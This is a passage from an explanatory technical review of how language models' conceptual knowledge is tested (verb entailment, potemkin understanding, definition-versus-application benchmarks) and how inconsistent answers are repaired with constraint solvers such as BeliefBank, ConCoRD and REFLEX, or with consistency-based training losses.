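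Performance varies between everyday subjects too. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models ten examples of a category in Italian and asked them to identify the category. The models were nearly perfect on animals, kitchen items and vehicles, but poor on furnishings, hobbies and stationery. They did better with everyday categories such as "fir" than with broader ones such as "plant". A test that uses only animals will therefore tend to overstate a model's ability.

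### Verbs and the effect of negation

Verbs can entail other verbs. Limping is a way of walking, so "Ann is limping" entails "Ann is walking". If "snore" excludes imitating the sound while awake, "Ann is snoring" entails "Ann is asleep", even though snoring isn't a way of sleeping.

Negating both sentences reverses the direction of entailment, as with any contrapositive. Everyone who is snoring is asleep, so "Ann is not asleep" entails "Ann is not snoring". The reverse doesn't hold, because many people sleep silently. "Nobody" has the same effect, so "Nobody slept" entails "Nobody snored". A template that adds "not" to both halves of a rule without swapping them will produce false rules.

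Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, tested eight models on verb entailment. They extracted 116,842 entailing pairs from WordNet and added the same number of pairs without an entailment. Each prompt gave two verbs with their definitions, in one of three forms:

- Direct: which verb entails the other, if either does?
- Indirect: the same question, with a definition in place of the word "entails". The definition was that when doing one thing you are also doing the other.
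- Reverse: does "not" plus the second verb entail "not" plus the first?

The last two columns of this table follow from the published scores and show how often each model answered yes to the Reverse question:

| Model | Direct accuracy | Indirect accuracy | Reverse accuracy | "Yes" to entailing pairs | "Yes" to other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 8% | 63% | 97% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 33% | 61% | 77% | 56% |
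| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 67% | 54% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 47% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon 7B | 35% | 42% | 53% | 91% | 86% |
| Vicuna 7B | 46% | 48% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| NeuralChat 7B | 62% | 36% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemma 7B | 45% | 42% | 56% | 63% | 51% |

A model that never found an entailment would score 50% in every accuracy column, and most of these scores are near or below that. Greco and colleagues rate GPT-3.5 best on the Reverse question because of its F1 of 0.72, but Vicuna got 0.67 by always answering yes.

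The Direct and Reverse questions are about the same implication, so their answers should match. Mistral affirmed 21% of the real entailments when asked directly and denied all of them in reverse, so its τ is 1. Vicuna affirmed about half directly and all of them in reverse, so its τ is 0. Each model gave the same answer to every Reverse question, so neither result is evidence of what the model had stored about the verbs.

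GPT-3.5's 14% on the Direct question is too low to be the result of guessing. The model must have had a systematic tendency, perhaps to read "entails" backwards. Adding examples to the prompt also had large and opposite effects. One set raised the share of entailing pairs that Llama 3 identified from 17% to 85%, but with the same set NeuralChat stopped finding any entailments. These results probably reflect how well the models understood the instructions more than what they knew about verbs.

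The choice of pairs causes further problems. About 98% of the WordNet entailments are like "limp" and "walk", so the scores barely cover cases like "snore" and "sleep". In a second experiment, Greco and colleagues used 380 pairs from HyperLex, a set of word pairs that people had rated for how far one is a type of the other. They counted all 380 as entailing, although some were antonyms and others only belonged to the same category. A model could therefore lose points for correctly denying that "rise" entails "fall".

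A tester can check word entailment without using the word "entails" by asking "Is everyone who is snoring asleep?" and, in a separate conversation, "Can someone be snoring while awake?" The correct answers are yes and no, so the pair also exposes a bias toward answering yes.

### Potemkin understanding

People who can define a concept can usually apply it, and exams rely on this. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, argues that we can't safely assume the same of language models. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every example or definition as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For instance, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time. A small set of questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every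 human misunderstanding. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still interprets the concept wrongly.

The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

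- Classifying: decide whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- Generating: write an example that meets extra conditions, such as a given theme and a required word.
- Editing: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing, but the classifying rate is on a different scale. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The rates for generating and editing were not doubled, so the models did worse on those tasks, with 40% of answers wrong.

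Averaging the seven models' results separately for each subject, and undoing the doubling, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Of the subjects tested, game theory was the easiest for the models when they had to recognise concepts and the hardest when they had to produce examples, while psychological biases were the reverse. The tasks themselves explain this better than faulty concepts do, because if faulty concepts were the main cause, the same subject should be hard in every task. A game theory prompt might require a payoff table in which one player chooses among three actions with given probabilities and the other's best response is a particular action. Building such a table takes arithmetic and planning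 as well as knowing what a best response is. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory.

The examples for classifying biases were 40 Reddit posts from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority verdict of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Whether the writer of a post shows "naive cynicism" is often debatable, so some of the 35% may be reasonable disagreement.

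### A model judging its own examples

In the same study's incoherence test, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept and then judge their own answers. They doubled the incoherence scores too, so GPT-4o's 0.64 means that its judgments contradicted its own answers 32% of the time, and o3-mini's 0.03 means 1.5% (the text of the paper gives the lowest score as 0.02). The average was 0.22, or 11%.

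Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had severe problems; the other seven models scored 0.19 or less. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly perfect. Gemini 2.0 gave inconsistent answers less than 5% of the time but got 27% of the ordinary classification questions wrong. It may have had stable concepts that differed from the experts', or its own examples may have been easier to judge.

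Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write and answer new questions based on benchmark questions the models had already answered correctly. The models then graded their own answers and deliberately flawed versions of them. Their grades were wrong 31% of the time (doubled to give the reported rate of 0.62). In one example, a Claude model described two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. The researchers call the overall rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also miss real errors when grading. But a model might fail to add a flaw when asked to and then correctly approve the answer, which would count as misunderstanding the concept even though the mistake was in the editing.

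### Faulty concept or faulty skill

In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft", where the scheme required a rhyme with "out". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

GPT-4o's mistake looks more like a faulty skill than a faulty concept, because it knew the rule and could recognise that its own line broke it. Similarly, many people who know what a sonnet is couldn't write one. The scores for models judging their own examples also mix concept and skill, because they count a bad line followed by a correct verdict as incoherence. Still, people who know what rhyme is can easily find a word that rhymes with "out", and the paper argues that no human would give this combination of answers.

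A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects that the paper has no human baseline and that doubling the failure rates makes them look worse. The post halves all three rates to correct for this, which wrongly turns 40% into 20%. Its writer still expects that people would make fewer errors than the models did. To address the keystone objection, the paper also requires correct classifications before counting a concept as known, but this improved later performance only modestly. In place of a human baseline, it gives examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept wouldn't make, which is weaker evidence than testing people.

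*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers the philosophical reply that explaining something and doing it usually go together in people, but may depend on separate mechanisms in a language model. Several mechanisms may also compete to determine an answer. One that handles rhyme correctly could be missing, inactive, wrongly applied, or outweighed by a less reliable one, and the wrong answer looks the same in each case. A model may also have too little computation available before it has to answer.

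There is evidence for some of these possibilities. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on models that failed to balance brackets, where strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They also discuss a small model trained on Manhattan taxi routes that sometimes implied impossible streets. Later work found an accurate map inside the model and traced the errors to how it located the taxi, although critics had inferred from them that it had no proper map. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o's rhyming failure has a similar cause.

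This reply doesn't make the failure harmless. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold, which is how reliably that understanding controls what the model does. Someone who wants a poem needs both. But if a tester wants to know whether the model has stored the right meaning for a word, a failure of hold wrongly suggests that it hasn't.

### Later tests of defining and using

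Models can also fail to apply a known definition in mathematics. After models failed an exercise, *CORE* (2025) asked them about the underlying concept, and in most cases they could state its definition and properties accurately.

If an error disappears when the prompt includes the relevant definition, the model probably failed to recall it, and if the error remains, the model probably failed to apply it. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, asks questions at three levels of difficulty in applying knowledge. With the relevant knowledge in the prompt, seven of eight models scored 83% to 100% at the middle level. At the hardest level, all eight scored 63% to 94%, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised scores by another 3 to 15 points.

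*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapts the potemkin tasks to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote each rule as a program, so a computer could apply each model's own definition exactly. They also judged, created and repaired examples, and worked backwards from a result. They solved 63% to 89% of 400 ordinary puzzles but completed all five tasks for only 21% to 58%.

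Models that wrote a correct program still gave wrong answers to other tasks, which is the real evidence of inconsistency. In those cases, the answer matched the program only 21% of the time. Beger and colleagues take this figure as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but a low figure was almost guaranteed. A wrong answer can match a correct program only if the program fails on that example or the answer was marked wrong for another reason.

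Some of those mistakes arose because the model's answers vary between runs. GPT-5.4 completed all five tasks for 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. On 20 puzzles it had completed before, trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating a single task five times exposed one in 20.2%. Without the task of creating examples, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without changing the task. A tester should measure this variation before attributing failures to a gap between defining something and using it.

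Stating a definition is also easier than noticing a bad one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on altered definitions of software terms, and 69 of them fooled every model. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. Some of these definitions left out something essential, which the reasoning models filled in from their own knowledge. A model might likewise accept "A bachelor is a man" by supplying "unmarried" itself, so a wrong verdict on a definition doesn't prove that the model has stored the wrong one.

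### Isolating word meaning

The designs differ in what else could cause an error:

| Task | Other possible causes of an error |
|---|---|
| Is a poodle an animal? | a yes-bias |
| Name the order that blue jays belong to. | missing biology |
| Does "not sleep" entail "not snore"? | trouble with "entail" or with negation |
| Does this post show naive cynicism? | a disputed label |
| Write an ABAB poem. | poor rhyming or planning |
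| Tom and his wife live in Leeds. Is Tom a bachelor? | few, if the sense is clear |

The last question comes closest to testing only the meaning of a word. It supplies all the facts the model needs about Tom, so inconsistent recall can't cause a conflict as it could with Kant, and answering takes no special skill. To test consistency, the tester asks for a definition of "bachelor" in one conversation and splits it into its conditions. The tester then writes descriptions of varied people and asks, in separate conversations, whether each person is a bachelor and whether they meet each condition. About half the people should be married, and the descriptions should imply whether each person is married without using the words "married" or "unmarried".

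If a model calls Tom a bachelor but denies that he is unmarried, the tester should first repeat both questions to rule out random variation in the answers, then ask again with the model's own definition of "bachelor" in the prompt. If the conflict disappears, the model probably wasn't using the definition when it first answered. If it remains, asking the model to check each condition in the definition before giving a verdict shows whether it has trouble combining them.

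## Repairing inconsistent answers with a constraint solver

When two answers conflict, the model's other answers may show which one is wrong. If a model calls Tom a bachelor and denies that he is unmarried, but also says that he has a wife and a mother-in-law, the mistake is probably "bachelor". A constraint solver is a program that can compare hundreds of answers at once in this way and resolve the conflicts by changing the answers that carry the smallest total penalty. It works on a stored list of answers, without retraining the model.

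### Weighted MaxSAT

Most of these systems use weighted MaxSAT, the problem of labeling each statement in a set true or false to minimize the total weight of broken rules. Solvers take each rule as a clause, a list of alternatives at least one of which must be true. For example, "If a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" becomes "A poodle is not a dog, or a poodle has a tail".

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) distinguishes hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, from soft clauses, which a solution may break for a penalty equal to the clause's weight. In its example, the hard clauses are "x₁ or x₂" and "if x₂, then x₃". The soft clauses are "not x₁", with a weight of 1, and "not x₃", with a weight of 3. Making x₁ true and the others false gives a penalty of 1. Making x₁ false forces x₂ and therefore x₃ to be true, for a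 penalty of 3. The solver therefore makes only x₁ true. This solution has the lowest penalty for the given weights, but it may not match the facts.

### How BeliefBank works

*BeliefBank* keeps a growing list of a model's answers and repairs it as new questions arrive. Kassner and colleagues describe a cycle with five steps:

1. Ask the model a yes/no question and store the sentence, the verdict and the model's confidence, as in ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9).

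2. Turn each stored answer into a soft clause. Changing the answer about the poodle would cost 0.9, multiplied by a scaling factor that sets how much the model's confidence counts against the rules.

3. Turn each constraint into another soft clause with its own weight.

4. Run the solver, a program called Z3, on all the clauses together.

5. Change every stored answer that differs from the solution.

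The scaling factor matters because marking every statement false would satisfy all the constraints. It would even satisfy the backward rules, such as the one from "has a tail" to a list of animals, since their conditions would be false too. Only the penalty for overruling the model's "yes" answers prevents this solution.

The system can also add stored answers to later prompts. Macaw, the model in the experiment, wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt stated that a swallow is not a fish. The system adds three stored answers to each prompt, choosing those that would conflict most with a possible reply. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, for example, it might add that a poodle is a dog and a mammal, because a "no" would conflict with both.

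### The pine example

In Macaw's answers, a pine is a plant, a vertebrate and a tree. Suppose its confidence, used unscaled as the weight of each answer, was 0.9 for "plant", 0.6 for "vertebrate" and 0.95 for "tree". These weights are invented, as is the weight of 1 for each rule below.

Nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. *BeliefBank* writes this as two rules, one in each direction, and both become the same clause, so breaking the exclusivity costs 2. With only "plant" and "vertebrate" to consider, the solver would reject "vertebrate" at a cost of 0.6, since rejecting "plant" would cost 0.9. Adding "tree" and the rule that every tree is a plant gives eight possibilities:

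| Answers changed to "no" | Cost of the changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| vertebrate | 0.60 | 0 | **0.60** |
| plant | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| tree | 0.95 | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| vertebrate, plant | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| vertebrate, tree | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
| plant, tree | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| all three | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |

The solver again rejects "vertebrate". Rejecting "plant" instead would now carry a much larger penalty, because the solver would also have to either break the rule about trees or reject "tree".

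The extra answer can also change the outcome. If Macaw had been 0.95 confident in "vertebrate", a solver without the answer about trees would have wrongly rejected "plant", because the penalty for doing so would have been 0.9 rather than 0.95. With that answer and its rule, the smallest penalty for rejecting "plant" is 1.85, so the solver correctly rejects "vertebrate" for a penalty of 0.95.

### BeliefBank's results and errors

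Kassner and colleagues put the questions to Macaw in ten batches. These are the scores after the last batch, with consistency defined as 1 − τ:

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Feedback, random answers about the same thing | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| Feedback, relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0% |

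Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points but left consistency unchanged, so accuracy can improve without a gain in consistency. The solver helped more as answers accumulated. With it, F1 rose from 72.3 after the first batch to 85.8 after the tenth, while consistency fell from 98.2% to 96.0%. In a small additional test, a person corrected the wrong answers that remained after the first batch, six on average. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of those corrections.

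Nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements that it accepted as true, such as "A poodle is a bathroom". Its recall was about 98%, meaning that it accepted nearly all the true statements, but its precision was about 54%, so almost half of the statements it accepted were false. If a tenth of the 12,525 statements are true, these rates imply about 1,050 wrong "yes" answers and 25 wrong "no" answers.

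Exclusivity rules are well suited to removing wrong "yes" answers, but raising the confidence cut-off for accepting a statement might also have removed many of them. Kassner and colleagues did not compare the solver with this much simpler repair, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a solver.

The solver also introduced new errors, such as changing "A rat is not a cat" to "A rat is a cat". Suppose the penalty for changing that answer is 0.95 and five weak rules, each with a weight of 0.25, favour the change. Breaking all five would incur a penalty of 1.25, so the solver changes the answer, even though no single rule is strong evidence that a rat is a cat. Making definitional rules hard constraints would help in some cases. For example, if the model had also answered that a rat is a rodent, a hard rule that no rodent is a cat would force the solver to overturn that answer too.

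Feedback can also spread errors. When the system included Macaw's earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw's answer to whether a poodle is a dog changed from yes to no. Re-asking every question with relevant answers from the full uncorrected list gave an F1 of only 74.5, so correcting answers along the way helped.

### ConCoRD: rules from an inference model

*BeliefBank* relies on hand-written rules, so it works only on subjects for which someone has written them. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the rules with the judgements of a second model trained on natural language inference. The system, ConCoRD, first collects one or more candidate answers to each question, with their probabilities. It turns each question and answer into a statement, and the inference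 model judges whether one statement entails or contradicts another. A MaxSAT solver then picks the best combination of answers given these probabilities and judgements.

For example, a model might rank "Tbilisi" as the most likely capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model detects a contradiction, and the solver replaces the less certain answer with "Kabul", the model's second choice for Afghanistan.

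ConCoRD sets its costs as follows, for an answer with probability p above 0.5 and a relation that the inference model detects with probability r:

cost of rejecting the answer = β × log(p / (1 − p))

cost of breaking the relation = −(1 − β) × log(1 − r)

If β is 1, the system keeps the original answers, and if β is 0, it ignores the model's confidence. Because ConCoRD uses a logarithm, it protects very confident answers much better than *BeliefBank* does. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the penalty for rejecting an answer by a tenth in *BeliefBank*, but more than doubles it in ConCoRD.

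Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of Macaw on the *BeliefBank* facts. They also ran their solver with the hand-written rules in place of the inference model's judgements:

| Model and repair | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, none | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Macaw-Large, ConCoRD | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-Large, hand-written rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-3B, none | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Macaw-3B, ConCoRD | 0.931 | 0.947 |
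| Macaw-3B, hand-written rules | 0.905 | 0.936 |

For Macaw-Large, the hand-written rules produced the highest consistency but a lower F1 than ConCoRD. The lower F1 is surprising because most of the test labels were derived from those rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out doubtful ones may work better than rigidly applying a fixed list of rules.

ConCoRD's consistency figures are more informative than *BeliefBank*'s because the solver used relations from the inference model, but the researchers scored its answers against the hand-written rules. The test is not fully independent, since they used *BeliefBank* data to tune the settings and to help train the program that writes the statements.

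Before any repair, Macaw-Large had an F1 of 83.1 out of 100 here, while the same size of Macaw had 69.3 in the earlier experiment on nearly the same facts. The most likely reason is the wording of the questions. The difference of about 14 points is almost as large as the 16.5 points gained by *BeliefBank*'s solver, so a tester should try other prompts before building a repair system.

ConCoRD depends on the inference model being right. With Macaw-3B, F1 ranged from 0.892 to 0.931 across three inference models. The more useful type of relation also differed between question-answering models. Using only contradictions raised Macaw-Large's F1 to 0.892, while using only entailments lowered it slightly to 0.827. For Macaw-3B, entailments alone gave 0.917 and contradictions alone gave 0.865.

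ConCoRD is also limited by comparing statements in pairs. Any two of Macaw's three conflicting answers about magpies, birds and wings are consistent with each other, so the inference model would have to supply the missing fact itself to detect the conflict. The roughly 149 statements about each animal or plant already form about 22,000 ordered pairs. Cheng and colleagues note that the work of checking transitivity grows with the cube of the number of statements, so 149 statements would have about 3.3 million combinations to check.

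### REFLEX: rules from the model's own reasons

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that gets the rules as well as the answers from the tested model. REFLEX turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for reasons that would make the statement true. In separate prompts, the model classifies each reason as true or false and classifies whether the reasons imply the statement. REFLEX then prompts for reasons behind those reasons, down to a fixed depth.

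In one case, the model accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two claims imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it rejected that conclusion. The rule it broke came from the model itself, whereas the rules in *BeliefBank* came from outside the model.

REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, with a soft rule that exactly one of the two is true. A hard rule requires at least one of the options to be true, and a soft rule discourages more than one from being true. The resulting graph has over 350 statements and 80 constraints per question, and a MaxSAT solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. The solver can reject a bad answer, and it can also reject a bad rule by leaving it violated.

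The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions, using Entailer, a 2022 model with 11 billion parameters:

| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but the net gain in accuracy was only about five questions out of 1,623. The negation rules contributed most to this rise. On a development set, leaving them out lowered consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, while leaving out the model's own implications lowered it to 93.8%.

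In the REFLEX paper, Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that the system got wrong. About 30% involved a missing rule, and another 30% involved a false belief that the solver failed to correct. For example, the model assigned high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled as false the statement that deltas always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that label to fit the other two.

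REFLEX assumes that the model's other beliefs are generally more accurate than the answer under review. This is plausible when the answer is an isolated mistake, but not when the same misunderstanding produced both the answer and the reasons for it.

### Locating conflicts across queries

A newer approach checks each answer as it arrives. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used 390 short cases, such as scheduling problems, each with several related questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as entailed by the case, contradicted by it, or unknown. The prompt contains the facts of the case, so this tests inference, but the repair method could also work on facts stored in the model.

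The system prompts the model to translate each answer into a logical formula, then adds that formula to those for the case and the earlier answers. A satisfiability solver checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formulas that conflict on their own. The system gives this subset to the model, which generates a revision that may change the new answer or withdraw an earlier one. After two failed attempts, the system changes the new answer to "unknown".

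*From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which repairs translations of logic problems, describes a simple way to find a core. The program removes each item in turn and leaves it out if the rest still conflict. In the pine example, the items are the three answers and the two facts that trees are plants and that plants aren't vertebrates. If the program removes "plant" first, the rest still conflict because "tree" implies "plant", and the final core contains "tree", "vertebrate" and both facts. If it removes "tree" first, the final core contains "plant", "vertebrate" and the fact that plants aren't vertebrates. Both cores are correct, but neither shows which answer is wrong. The prompt in *From Errors to Proofs* therefore lets the model leave its translation unchanged if the original problem has no solution.

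Salla and colleagues measured the share of question sets whose answers could all be true together. These are their results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Consistent sets | Accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 56% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 84% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 samples | 63% | 86% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 88% | 82% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 94% | 85% | 1.55 |

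Repair made the answers far more consistent, but majority voting, which uses no solver, was more accurate. Voting was also more accurate for the other four models in the full comparison, by one percentage point each time. Repair took much less time than voting, so it may still be the better choice where contradictions are harmful. Showing the model the core during repair added little, raising the share of consistent sets across the five models from 88% to 91%.

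Salla and colleagues report that the system didn't gain consistency by answering "unknown" more often, since the share of such answers rose by less than one percentage point. But the figures from their second comparison are hard to reconcile. The check alone raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%, while the share of "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%. If the check repairs a set by changing at least one of its roughly five answers to "unknown", that share should have risen by about 6 percentage points.

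Translating the model's answers into formulas is another source of error. Human reviewers judged about 93% of the formulas faithful to the answers. When a translation is wrong, the solver may find a conflict that isn't in the answers or miss a real one.

### What a repaired score can show

Kassner and colleagues make clear that the rise in *BeliefBank*'s consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% is an improvement in the larger system, not in Macaw itself. Macaw's weights did not change, so without the stored list it would give the same conflicting answers again.

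The rise in consistency also doesn't show that the larger system's answers are better. The solver is designed to break as few of its rules as possible, so a high score against those rules mainly shows that it did so. A tester could demonstrate this by shuffling the rules' conclusions, so that "dog" might imply "has leaves". The solver would still improve its score against the shuffled rules, but accuracy would probably fall.

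Repair can add errors while removing a contradiction. If the solver has only two answers about a pine, "plant" with a confidence of 0.6 and "vertebrate" with 0.9, it keeps "vertebrate" and rejects "plant", so both answers are wrong.

Accuracy is therefore the better evidence, provided that the correct answers don't come from the solver's rules. *BeliefBank*'s gain from 69.3 to 85.8 only partly meets this condition, because most of its labels came from those rules. The gain is still some evidence, since the solver had to choose which answers to keep without seeing the labels. ConCoRD's results on questions about pictures meet the condition, because their labels didn't come from the solver's rules. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another.

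The source of the rules also matters. People checked *BeliefBank*'s rules, so the system could use facts about animals and plants that Macaw may not have known. ConCoRD drew on a second model's knowledge. REFLEX used only the tested model's own beliefs, and its accuracy hardly changed. The three systems were tested on different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with much of the accuracy gain coming from the information in the rules.

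Forecasting is a stricter test because the answers can be checked against what happened. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with 1,587 questions and generated related ones for each, making groups of about seven including the original. GPT-5.1 forecast each event separately, with access to web search. The researchers then compared several ways of improving the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

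| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.79% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts | +3.98% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.57% | −53.45% |
| Train a small model to revise the forecasts | −9.32% | −82.52% |

The first two methods removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other made it worse. Averaging, which used no rules, improved accuracy more than either. The small trained model did best, but its accuracy didn't depend on being trained for consistency. The Brier score still improved by 9.69% without that part of the training, but by only 2.67% without the reasoning behind the original forecasts, so knowing why two forecasts differ seems more useful than knowing that they conflict.

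Making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate, as an example from Yuan and colleagues shows. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, and the nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. This change improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

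Even in the second case, the total squared error falls, from 0.040 to 0.025. The forecasts that obey these rules form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two consistent forecasts is also consistent. Moving an inconsistent forecast to the nearest point in a convex set brings it closer to every point in the set, and if the rules are correct, the actual outcomes are one of those points. The total squared error across a group therefore falls whatever the outcomes are. Because the method guarantees this, a small gain in accuracy across all the questions is weak evidence of better judgement. The 2.79% in the table covers only the original questions, where no gain is guaranteed.

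Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini. Their system generated related questions and adjusted the forecasts to remove any conflict that a bettor could exploit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or make them more consistent on other rules. Across forecasters, though, those with fewer violations tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the measure and the questions.

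A tester evaluating a repair system should therefore make four checks:

- Score the answers against rules that the solver didn't have. These must not follow from the rules it did have. If the solver has rules from "poodle" to "dog" and from "dog" to "animal", the rule from "poodle" to "animal" tests nothing new.
- Measure accuracy on answers that people labelled directly or that events settled.
- Compare the repair with simpler methods at a similar cost, such as a higher cut-off for "yes" or the average of several samples.
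- Count how many wrong answers the solver corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. A system that corrects 60 and spoils 50 has the same net gain as one that corrects 10 and spoils none, but its individual changes are much less trustworthy.

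## Training a model to respect implications

A constraint solver corrects a stored list of answers without changing the model. Training changes the model's weights, so the model may afterwards answer more consistently without a solver. But training can also lower the violation rate just by making the model accept fewer statements.

### Why ordinary training never compares two answers

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to maximise this sum over a set of examples:

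Σ log P(correct answer | question)

Each training example contains one question. An example about whether Kant was a lifelong bachelor makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to that question. If no example covers whether he had a wife, the model's answer to that question changes only as a side effect, because both answers depend on the same weights. Reinforcement learning usually has the same limitation, since it rewards one response at a time. Pres and colleagues accept that such training could make a model consistent if the data covered enough related questions, but they think developers have nearly exhausted the data they can easily get.

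A loss over pairs combines the probabilities of "yes" that the model gives to two related questions, asked separately, into a single number. Each training step then adjusts the weights to make the two answers more consistent with each other.

### The semantic loss

Take the rule from "Tom is a bachelor" to "Tom is unmarried". Let p be the model's probability for the condition and q its probability for the conclusion. If we treat the answers as independent, as in weighted model counting, the rule holds with probability 1 − p(1 − q). The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

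loss = −log(1 − p(1 − q))

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced this kind of loss. One use was to help image classifiers learn from unlabelled images by requiring them to choose exactly one label per image.

| Answers | p (bachelor) | q (unmarried) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Affirms the conclusion | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
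| Denies the condition | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Rejects both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unsure of both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Denying that Tom is a bachelor lowers the loss exactly as much as affirming that he is unmarried, and rejecting both statements lowers it further. The direction of training depends on the model's starting values of p and q. When p + q is less than 1, a small fall in p reduces the loss more than an equal rise in q, so training tends to make a model that already favours "no" favour it more strongly.

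Other losses built from logical rules have the same problem. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) gives an example with the rule that ravens are black. A model that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could end up at 0.3 and 1, making it certain of the conclusion but only half as confident in the condition. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained BERT for consistency, most of the apparent improvement came from its answers meeting the condition less often.

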